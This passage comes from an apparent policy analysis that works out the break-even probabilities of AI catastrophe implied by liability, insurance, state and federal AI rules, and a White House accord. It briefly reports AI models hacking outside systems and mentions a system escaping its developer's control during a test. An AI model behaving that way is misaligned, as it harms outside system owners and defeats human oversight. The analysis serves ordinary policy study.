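where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *q* is the probability of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. As an illustration, suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 quadrillion loss, roughly the value of a billion statistical lives. The expected loss is $10 billion. If a near miss has a 10% chance, the award must be $100 billion. The court has to supply both probabilities, and a tenfold error in either one changes the award tenfold.

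The clinical trial example leaves out *q*. If the near miss had a 10% chance of happening, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the cost of the risk. The general formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* does adjust for *q*, because it divides each victim's harm by the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. But Weil then suggests estimating that total from the harm the system actually did, which removes the adjustment.

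A $100 billion award is also ten times the usual insurance limit, so the judgment-proof problem returns unless near misses are common. Weil says if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover losses up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. With an insurable maximum of $10 billion, his rule gives these limits on the losses that punitive damages can cover.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Largest catastrophe that punitive damages can cover |
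|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion |
| 100,000 (as in the illustration) | $1 quadrillion |
| 1 million | $10 quadrillion |

Nobody knows how common near misses will be. Weil admits that his proposal works badly if dangerous systems tend to behave well until they can do enormous damage. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. To discourage this, his formula gives larger awards for harms that are closely linked to the catastrophic risk, and the court has to estimate this link too. A harm gets a weight of 1 if the measures that would halve it would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and a weight of 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%.

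Weil expects each side to bring experts and the jury to choose between them. He argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as they are right on average. But this fails when some awards are too large to collect. Suppose the right award is $8 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $14 billion. If the company can pay only $10 billion, it pays $6 billion on average.

His better argument is that every program to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, even if no one states it. A jury at least estimates the risk after a particular system has failed in a particular way, while a regulator has to estimate it before anything has happened.

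American law would have to change, since courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the victim's loss. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than judges to make the change.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. The regulator would estimate how much harm a model could do, and the insurer would estimate how likely that harm was. A developer that couldn't find a policy it could afford could release the model only by showing that it had enough money of its own.

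An insurance premium gives an upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the probability of a loss. An insurer that charges $50 million a year to cover a single possible loss of $10 billion presumably thinks the loss has less than a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Its estimate may be much lower, because the premium also has to cover expenses, profit and the risk that the estimate is wrong.

Companies have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm would spend 70% of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise bear. But requiring insurance doesn't always make people more careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that a requirement tends to help when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to do harm when they can't, because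 insured clients no longer pay for their own accidents. An AI insurer could easily check whether a developer had tested a model, but it would struggle to judge whether the test could detect a dangerous model.

Insurance also doesn't make a developer consider losses above the policy's limit. Even the premium for an unlimited policy wouldn't reflect the risk of extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay for it.

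### Liability caps and safe harbors

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US nuclear plant operators to insure themselves up to a limit and caps their liability there, so the public in effect bears any larger loss. Such a cap makes sense if losses above the limit are very unlikely, or if safety regulation already controls them. Weil opposes such a cap for AI because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but don't know how to do the same for advanced AI systems.

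A supporter of a cap on AI liability must believe that the cap increases the risk of catastrophe very little. A cap that brought $1 billion a year in extra benefits would only break even if it raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A cap set above what a company could pay anyway would hardly change the company's incentives.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make rival AI companies pay for damages above the limit. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Regulators might judge that by its computing power and AI revenue, so a company that made its models safer without reducing either might owe the same share. Ten companies that could pay $10 billion each would together cover $100 billion, a tenth of the damages from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

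A safe harbor protects developers from liability if they meet certain standards. Anthropic proposed something close to this in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. According to Weil, under the letter's proposal developers would be liable for a catastrophe only if their safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to the harm. Weil objects that best practices may be inadequate when nobody has solved the underlying technical problem.

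Whether a safe harbor is reasonable depends on the risk that remains when developers meet its standards. Suppose the standards cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.1%. The remaining expected loss is $1 million if the harm would cost $1 billion, but $1 billion if it would cost $1 trillion. Someone could therefore support a safe harbor for ordinary accidents and oppose it for catastrophes.

### How insurers treat AI in practice

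Proposals for compulsory insurance assume that insurers will sell it, but many have been moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. In 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Silent alarm* (Insurance News, 2026) reported in April that insurers were "moving to shut down AI exposures", and *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described the same trend in July. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes.

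Many other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market is split, with no clear standard, and that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

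Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. The Canadian company Armilla began offering one through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies mostly protect businesses against errors by the AI systems they use, so we can learn little from their prices about the chance of a catastrophe.

An insurer may refuse to cover a risk because it can't estimate the probability, or because many clients could suffer losses at once, so the exclusions don't show that insurers think AI disasters are likely. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million. If all the businesses rely on the same AI model and it fails for everyone or no one, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion, so it might refuse to cover them even though it thinks each loss is unlikely.

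### Estimating losses nobody has seen

Insurers usually estimate risks from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts also can't list everything that might go wrong. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the last two groups.

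One proposal would have a team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat the process, and decision-makers would combine the results. Each new scenario adds to the total an expected loss that would otherwise be missing.

Separating the teams seems wise, because people who have just invented a vivid story may find it too believable. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since underwriters can give an implausible scenario a low probability.

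Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for insuring against AI catastrophes. In 2024, a US government program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. The program specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed, but didn't ask how likely the attack was. Insurers can estimate such losses from the buildings and workers they cover in the area. To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, they would have to rely on much the same arguments as everyone else.

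### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

Even a company that could pay for any harm might take too much risk because it underestimates the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies this problem with a model in which a developer can test a product on some of the public before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

In one model, charging the developer for the harm it causes works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a product would earn $100 million, and the regulator thinks it has a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of damage. The regulator expects $200 million of damage, so it wants to stop the release. A developer who puts the chance at 0.1% expects to pay only $20 million and goes ahead.

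The regulator could correct this by charging ten times the damage, but only if it knew what the developer believed. Under that rule, a developer who already agreed with the regulator would expect to pay ten times too much and might withhold a useful product.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider charging the developer in advance, based on the regulator's estimate. In their model, this gets the final release decision almost right when the population is large, because the only error comes from the developer's view of the harm it will suffer itself as one member of the public. Testing is a larger problem, because an optimistic developer expects good results and so tests the product on too many people. To correct that, the regulator would again need to know the developer's beliefs, and developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, since this would lower the charge.

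The proposed solution is to regulate in two stages. The regulator first either approves the product immediately or limits how many people can take part in a test. After a test, it approves or bans the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the limits are the same for optimistic and pessimistic developers. The policy also works when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

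The regulator still needs its own estimate of the harm, and the quality of the policy depends on that estimate. The model also assumes that the regulator can undo a test by withdrawing the product. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that might escape its developer's control during the test.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address overoptimistic developers, since it brings in a more cautious company, the insurer. An insurance premium resembles the charge in advance, but it is based on the insurer's estimate instead of the regulator's. The model therefore supports compulsory insurance more strongly than liability alone, at least for harms that insurers will cover.

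### Bills in Congress and European law

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would create a safe harbor for developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The full Senate had not voted on either bill by the end of 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't give victims a new right to sue.

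In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that a developer's fault had caused their harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and completed the withdrawal that October.

The EU has kept a separate law on defective products, which now covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into effect. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective. A company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often don't yet know how to detect the failures that worry people most.

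### Would liability deter useful products?

Critics of strict liability worry that it would discourage innovation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung raised this concern in a Lawfare article. In his reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil argues that strict liability, properly applied, discourages a product only when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefits, and that society should want developers to hold back in such cases. He adds that rules written by regulators would slow innovation at least as much for the same reduction in risk.

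This reply works only if the developer receives most of the benefits. Suppose a medical AI system would bring society $500 million in benefits and cause $200 million in expected harm, and its developer would earn $100 million of the benefits. Strict liability would make the developer abandon a product with a net benefit of $300 million. Weil proposes subsidizing valuable kinds of AI directly instead of letting every developer ignore the harm it causes. In this example, a subsidy of a little over $100 million would be enough.

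Subsidies are a good answer in principle, but a government has to recognize which products deserve them and pay for them. If it can't, the case for full liability is strongest where the possible harm is very large compared with the benefits that developers can't capture.

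## Vetoing or pre-empting AI rules

Blocking an AI rule also relies on assumptions about probabilities. For someone who opposes a rule because of its cost, the break-even probability is the highest baseline probability at which opposition makes sense. In this section, "catastrophe" means a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, unless otherwise stated.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes a legislative analysis that describes the targets as models "so advanced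 that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Opponents raised three main objections. Developers would have to pay for compliance. Those who publish their models' parameters for anyone to use might stop, since they can't control what others do with the models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised this concern on behalf of universities and small companies. OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Opponents mostly didn't give dollar figures, so the table is an illustration, based on the assumption that the bill would have removed 10% of the danger.

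| Costs counted | Total per year | Highest yearly probability at which opposition makes sense, $1 trillion catastrophe | The same, if all Americans would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance only | $100 million | 0.1% | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Compliance and fewer open models | $500 million | 0.5% | 1 in 680,000 |
| These and some lost innovation | $2 billion | 2% | 1 in 170,000 |
| These and much more lost innovation | $20 billion | 20% | 1 in 17,000 |

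Compliance is the easiest of these costs to estimate and matters least. An opponent who expects total costs of $2 billion can believe that a catastrophe has a 15% chance of happening within ten years and still oppose the bill, because the break-even probability of 2% a year adds up to about 18% over ten years. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would have to believe the probability was much lower to oppose the bill on these grounds. If the worst plausible harm were $500 million, the bill would not be worth its costs even if such a disaster happened every year, since preventing a tenth of them would save only $50 million a year.

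Druzin and colleagues make a precautionary argument for regulation, that a "non-zero" risk of a harm as large as extinction obliges governments to act. They say most experts who warn of extinction claim only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that a non-zero risk is enough only when the rule costs very little for what it achieves. At a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction, the bill is worthwhile if compliance is its only cost, but not if it costs $2 billion.

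### Four routes to opposition

People can oppose a rule because they think the risk is low, the rule would not work, it costs too much, or a better rule is available. Only the first reason is directly about AI. Any one of these reasons, if good enough, justifies opposing the rule, so a supporter has to answer all four.

In his veto message, Newsom mainly argued that the bill would not work. He wrote that it might give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and his position is consistent with a high estimate of the danger. At a cost of $2 billion a year, a bill that removed 0.5% of the risk instead of 10% would break even only if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 40%.

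Newsom also wanted a better rule, and a year later he signed the disclosure law SB 53. That counts in his favor, since many politicians who promise a better law never produce one. But SB 53 is less strict than the bill he vetoed and does not require developers to withhold a dangerous model. It also uses a compute threshold, so it only partly addresses his objection about small models.

OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier AI. The law professor John McGinnis had made a broader case in *Accelerating AI* (2010), arguing that governments could not enforce limits on AI against foreign rivals and would do better to fund research on making AI safe. His argument applies much better to a ban than to a testing requirement.

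Anthropic came closest to an explicit calculation about SB 1047. After lawmakers amended the bill, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. Supporters such as the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio stressed that the bill's requirements for developers were small compared with the danger.

#### When a better rule justifies blocking this one

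Preferring another rule is a reason to block the present one only if blocking it makes the other more likely. Suppose a state law would remove 10% of the danger, and a federal law replacing it would remove 20%. If the federal law has a 30% chance of passing while the state law stands, then, ignoring costs, blocking the state law reduces the danger on average only if it raises that chance above 65%. This threshold doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is, so two people who disagree about that likelihood could still settle whether to block the state law by agreeing on how blocking it would affect the federal law's chances.

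### The federal effort to override state laws

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law. Its supporters say differing state rules burden companies and slow innovation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration's AI plan that summer tied funding to each state's "AI climate", according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. By November, Republicans were promoting new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

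President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the steps:

- In December 2025, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
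- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. That objection is about legal authority and doesn't depend on any view of the risk.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would make large developers publish safety frameworks. The June draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year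 preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law overriding the states. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

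#### What pre-emption assumes

Druzin and colleagues note that state AI laws outside California mostly deal with issues like privacy, deepfakes and discrimination. Much of this dispute therefore has nothing to do with catastrophes, and someone who wants to override those laws may simply think they are bad.

Suppose that state laws about catastrophic risk cost $1 billion a year and remove 5% of the danger. If Congress doesn't replace them, overriding them makes sense only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2%. The length of the override matters if the danger is growing. A chance that starts at 0.4% in the first year and rises by 0.4 points each year averages 0.8% over three years but 2.2% over ten, so a person with this forecast could support a three-year override and oppose the ten-year moratorium. All these figures are illustrative.

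If Congress replaces the state rules with federal ones that work as well, the override saves money without reducing safety, whatever the level of risk. Floor preemption, which lets states keep laws more protective than the federal one, guards against a weak federal law, but it would leave companies with some of the patchwork they complain about. Lawyers would also have to settle which state laws count as "more protective".

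A fall in share prices may show how much investors expect AI regulation to cost. Smith connects the Democrats' victory with a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares over the following days. If a tenth of that reflected the expected cost of AI safety rules, the rules would cost $250 billion. Rules that removed 10% of the danger of a single $1 trillion catastrophe would not be worth that much, because they would save at most $100 billion on average even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. If the catastrophe would kill all Americans, the rules would break even at a total probability of about 1 in 1,400. But the tenth is a guess, and share prices are a poor measure of what society would lose, because they reflect lost profits, some of which would go to customers or competitors.

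### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies met Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also mentions possible future "laws or regulations". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

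It is hard to infer a person's estimate of the risk from their support for such a cheap measure, but easier if they treat it as a substitute for a law. Suppose that proper audits would remove 10% of the danger, and that a law requiring them would cost $200 million a year more than the accord. For someone who trusts companies to keep only half their promises, the law would remove an extra 5% of the danger and be worth adding if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.4%. For someone who trusts them to keep 95% of their promises, the threshold is ten times higher, at 4%.

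Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a reason for that trust when he said that "safety is how trust is earned." Companies do lose customers when their products fail, but this incentive, like liability, is weakest for the largest disasters. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

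### What American politicians say

Two weeks before the accord, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted several leading politicians. The table sorts their reasons and those of the opponents already described.

| Opponent | Stated reason | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | The danger is a "hoax", and the government already has enough power over the companies | Low risk; better alternative |
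| House Speaker Mike Johnson | Fears of extinction are overstated, companies can "self-police", and a moratorium would help China | Low risk; better alternative; cost |
| Senator Thom Tillis | The danger isn't a hoax, but industry should design the rules before Congress makes some of them law | Better alternative |
| Gavin Newsom | SB 1047 covered the wrong models | Would not work; better alternative |
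| OpenAI | SB 1047 would slow innovation, and regulation should be federal | Cost; better alternative |
| John McGinnis | Governments can't enforce limits abroad and should fund safety research | Would not work; better alternative |

They all prefer some alternative, and only Trump and Johnson dispute the danger itself. Johnson's point about China applies to a moratorium, which would be far more burdensome than testing or reporting requirements, so it is not a reason to oppose those.

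Supporters in Congress also talk mostly about what would work. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent testing and rejects letting the industry do as it likes. She opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, which is the right condition under the calculation above. Senator Josh Hawley says the administration already does some testing informally, and he wants to make sure it continues. If he is right, his bill would cost little, but it would also add less safety than a program started from nothing. None of these politicians, on either side, gave a probability.

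### What waiting assumes

Some opponents accept that AI may become very dangerous but want to regulate it later, when the danger is clearer. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic took roughly this view in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that lawmakers could use the evidence to write better rules.

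Anthropic expected early rules to be ineffective. It was not relying on a low estimate of the risk, since Amodei says the company already believed that AI might one day threaten millions of lives or humanity itself. This explains how he could later ask for much stricter rules without changing his mind about the long-run danger.

Waiting works only if a warning comes early enough and the government then passes a rule in time. If each has a 50% chance, both happen 25% of the time. An early rule is useful in the other 75% of cases, and its break-even probability is

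p\* = *C* / (*e* × (1 − *s*) × *L*)

where *s* is the chance that a warning comes and a better rule follows in time. For an early rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes 10% of the danger of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the results are as follows. They are illustrations, and assume that the better rule would replace the early one.

| Chance of a warning and a better rule in time | Highest yearly probability at which waiting makes sense |
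|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 25% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 20% |

Waiting makes a large difference only if the later rule is almost certain to arrive. The case for waiting is stronger if a bad early law would prevent a good one, for example because politicians considered the matter closed. If the early rule would remove 10% of the danger, the later one would remove 40%, and the government can pass only one of them, then waiting reduces the danger more whenever the chance that the later rule arrives, *s*, is above 25%. Disclosure rules instead improve later rules, because they make warnings easier to notice.

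So far, warnings have come before any catastrophe. Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that showed how well AI could break into computer systems. He concludes that the risks "are clearly here" and that disclosure is no longer enough. He now wants qualified outsiders to test the most advanced models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

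The evidence that rules follow quickly is much weaker. California took a year to replace SB 1047 with a lighter law. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026), McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate but thought the process might not be quick. Roll Call reported that no safety bill had enough support to advance. The White House did respond within weeks, but with a voluntary accord.

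In the 17 months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Congress passed no law to replace the state rules. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows about 26-fold over that period. Amodei thinks current policy efforts are at least a year behind the technology. Warnings about one danger also may not help much with another. Lawmakers have learned a good deal about cybersecurity from the hacking incidents, but they might get no comparable warning about an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon before somebody used it.

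## Why support for a policy does not reveal one probability

Every policy considered so far has a break-even point, but these points are probabilities of different events. Some concern human extinction, while others concern a single AI model, a rival government or an act of Congress. The table gives one figure from the earlier illustrations for each case.

| Policy | What has to be likely enough | Break-even point | Other input that matters most |
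|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion for safety research | Extinction | 3%, if the money removes 1 in 100,000 of the danger | How much danger the money removes |
| Testing above a compute threshold | Harm from a model, given its training compute | 2% per model, for a $500 million harm | Size of the harm |
| One-year halt | Extinction | 0.76%, even if the halt removes all the danger | Whether future people count |
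| International halt | Rivals' compliance | 44% | How much danger cheating adds |
| Pacing with a risk cap and a deadline | Safety research being productive enough | 57% of the productivity Gan assumed (not a probability) | How long the deadline allows |
| Export controls on chips | Decisive AI arriving while the controls bind | 11% | Value of the advantage they secure |
| Liability for a developer that skips a $50 million precaution | Harm from the developer's own system | A reduction of 1 in 20,000 for society, but 1 in 200 for the developer | How much the developer can pay |
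| Blocking a state law to get a better federal one | The federal law passing | 65% | How well each law would work |

Only the rows on safety research and the one-year halt depend directly on the chance of extinction, so policy disputes are often about numbers other than "the risk of doom". Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 10% can disagree about an international halt because one of them expects China to cheat. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd can still support export controls. In the last row, the chance of a catastrophe cancels out of the calculation.

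Estimates of the risk of doom do matter in some disputes. Different starting estimates could explain most of the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project about pacing. But we know this from the views both have stated at length, not from the policies they support.

### One choice, several unknowns

Suppose Ana and Ben both support the testing rule that costs $2 billion a year, but for very different reasons.

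| | Yearly chance of catastrophe without the rule | Share of the danger removed | Loss | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 50% | $10 trillion | $5 billion |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | $1 trillion | $5 billion |

Ben thinks a catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as Ana does, yet both would keep the rule if it cost less than $5 billion and drop it if it cost more. Asking whether someone would keep the rule at different costs narrows down their probability only if we already know how large they think the loss would be and how effective they think the rule is. Otherwise, we learn only the product of these three estimates.

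Asking about other policies helps a little. Ana would pay up to $10 billion a year for a rule that removed all the danger, and Ben would pay up to $100 billion. From these answers we can work out how effective each of them thinks the testing rule is, but we still can't separate the probability from the loss. Ben would give the same answers if he put the probability at 1% and the loss at $10 trillion.

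### Why a bet does not settle it

One might try to isolate the probability by offering Ben a bet on the catastrophe, since the bet pays the same amount however bad the catastrophe is. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice, published in 1954, seems to promise that this will work. Savage showed that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, the person acts as if maximizing

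Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *p*(*s*) is its probability, *f*(*s*) is the result of the chosen option in that state, and *u* is how much the person values that result. Only one set of probabilities appears to fit the person's choices.

Choices reveal a single set of probabilities only if *u* is the same in every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that without this assumption, other probabilities are consistent with the same choices. If we replace *p*(*s*) with any other probabilities *q*(*s*), none of them zero, and multiply the value of each outcome in state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), the *q*s cancel. Every option then has the same expected utility as before, so the person makes the same choices.

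In Baccelli's example, someone is equally happy to bet on an event happening or on it not happening, for the same prize. No choice between bets can show whether they give the event a 50% chance, which is the natural reading, or give it a one-third chance and value prizes twice as much if it happens.

Baccelli also retells an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane about currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if an event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. A person whose bets in dollars imply a 50% chance of the event will make bets in euros that imply 33%. To choose between the two figures, we have to know which currency is worth the same to that person whether or not the event happens, and we can't learn that from the bets. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls the assumption of constant value a tacit convention, and concludes that probabilities inferred from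 choices need not represent what a person believes.

The assumption that money is worth the same whether or not the event happens is especially poor for AI catastrophes. If Ben thought a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and that money would be worth a tenth as much to him afterward, he would bet as if the chance were about 1%. If the catastrophe would kill him, winning would be worth nothing to him, so his bets wouldn't reveal how likely he thought it was.

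Life insurance, the main example in Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (1991), has a similar problem. Someone may buy a large policy because they expect to die soon, or because they care a great deal about their family's finances. Karni and Schmeidler also show that watching how people respond to evidence doesn't help us tell these explanations apart. If two sets of probabilities fit a person's choices today, both will fit tomorrow's choices after we update them on the same news.

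This problem can be partly solved when people can influence the event itself. Rescaling must use the same multipliers for every option, which can be impossible if the options change the probabilities in different ways. Baccelli proves that choices can identify a person's beliefs if the person has enough independent ways to shift the probabilities. AI policies are attempts to shift the probability of a catastrophe, but the proof assumes that every way of exerting influence is equally burdensome. A halt is far more burdensome than a reporting rule, and people disagree about how much more.

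The practical solution is to ask people to estimate the loss and the rule's effectiveness, then use the formula to check whether their position fits those estimates. If Ben puts the loss at $1 trillion, the reduction in danger from the rule at 5%, and the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, his expected benefit is only $50 million, so he needs another reason to support a rule that costs $2 billion.

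### Support for what comes next

People often support a policy because they expect it to lead to another policy. Casper and colleagues defend registration and reporting partly because governments need the information to decide on stricter rules. Amodei signed the White House Accord while calling it only a start.

Suppose a disclosure rule costs $200 million a year and removes 0.1% of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. By itself, the rule breaks even if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 20%. Now suppose it also raises by ten percentage points the chance of a later rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk. Counting a tenth of the later rule's costs and benefits, the break-even probability falls to about 1.9%. An analyst who looked only at the disclosure rule would conclude that its supporters must put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 20% or more, when about 1.9%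 would be enough to justify their support.

The same reasoning can lead people to oppose a policy. Someone who thinks disclosure is worthwhile may still oppose it because they fear it will lead to a ban. It may also be opposed by someone who wants a ban and fears that politicians will consider the matter closed once disclosure is required.

Other policies keep an option open, such as building the tools to verify a halt in AI development. Someone may think AI is probably fairly safe but see a 5% chance that researchers will discover an extreme danger. If the tools would be worth $100 billion in that case, that person should be willing to spend up to $5 billion on them now. Their support reflects the chance of learning something alarming, even if their current estimate of the danger is low.

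These effects belong in the formula as extra costs and benefits, so strategic supporters have break-even points too. It helps to ask them whether they would still want the rule if nothing could ever follow it. A "no" means that the dispute is about politics, and that their estimate of the rule's direct benefit is probably modest. (Commercial motives are harder to uncover this way, since a company that gains from a rule has every reason to give a public-spirited answer.)

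### Choosing without a single probability

Some people have no single probability to reveal. Suppose one expert tells an official that the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.01%, another says it is 5%, and the official can't tell who is right. If the $2 billion testing rule cuts the risk by a fifth, it has a net cost of almost $2 billion a year under the lower estimate and a net benefit of $8 billion a year under the higher one.

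An official who wants to avoid large mistakes can adopt the rule without deciding between the experts. Adopting it wrongly costs $2 billion, while rejecting it wrongly costs four times as much. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a law professor's critique of break-even analysis, lists several formal methods for such cases:

- α-maxmin, which gives a weight of α to the worst estimate and the rest to the best;
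- the Klibanoff–Marinacci–Mukerji model, which considers how plausible each estimate is and how much the official dislikes not knowing which is right;
- safe minimum standards, which discard any strategy known to be dangerous;
- reliability constraints, which keep the odds of a specified disaster below a set level.

Under α-maxmin, the testing rule passes whenever α is above about 20%. Officials who judge everything by the worst case will support it even if they think the pessimist is probably wrong. Officials who have no special dislike of uncertainty but give the pessimist a 25% chance of being right will also support it. Baccelli notes the same difficulty with measures of this kind, which appear to mix a person's beliefs with their aversion to uncertainty when inferred from choices.

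The AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month is a reliability constraint, meaning that it limits how much risk a company may create. Someone could support it while holding almost any belief about how much risk companies are creating now.

Break-even analysis still helps someone who wants a policy that does tolerably well under many beliefs, because it shows the range of probabilities over which the policy does well. The testing rule pays for itself at any yearly chance above 1%. Below that it loses money, but never more than $2 billion a year.

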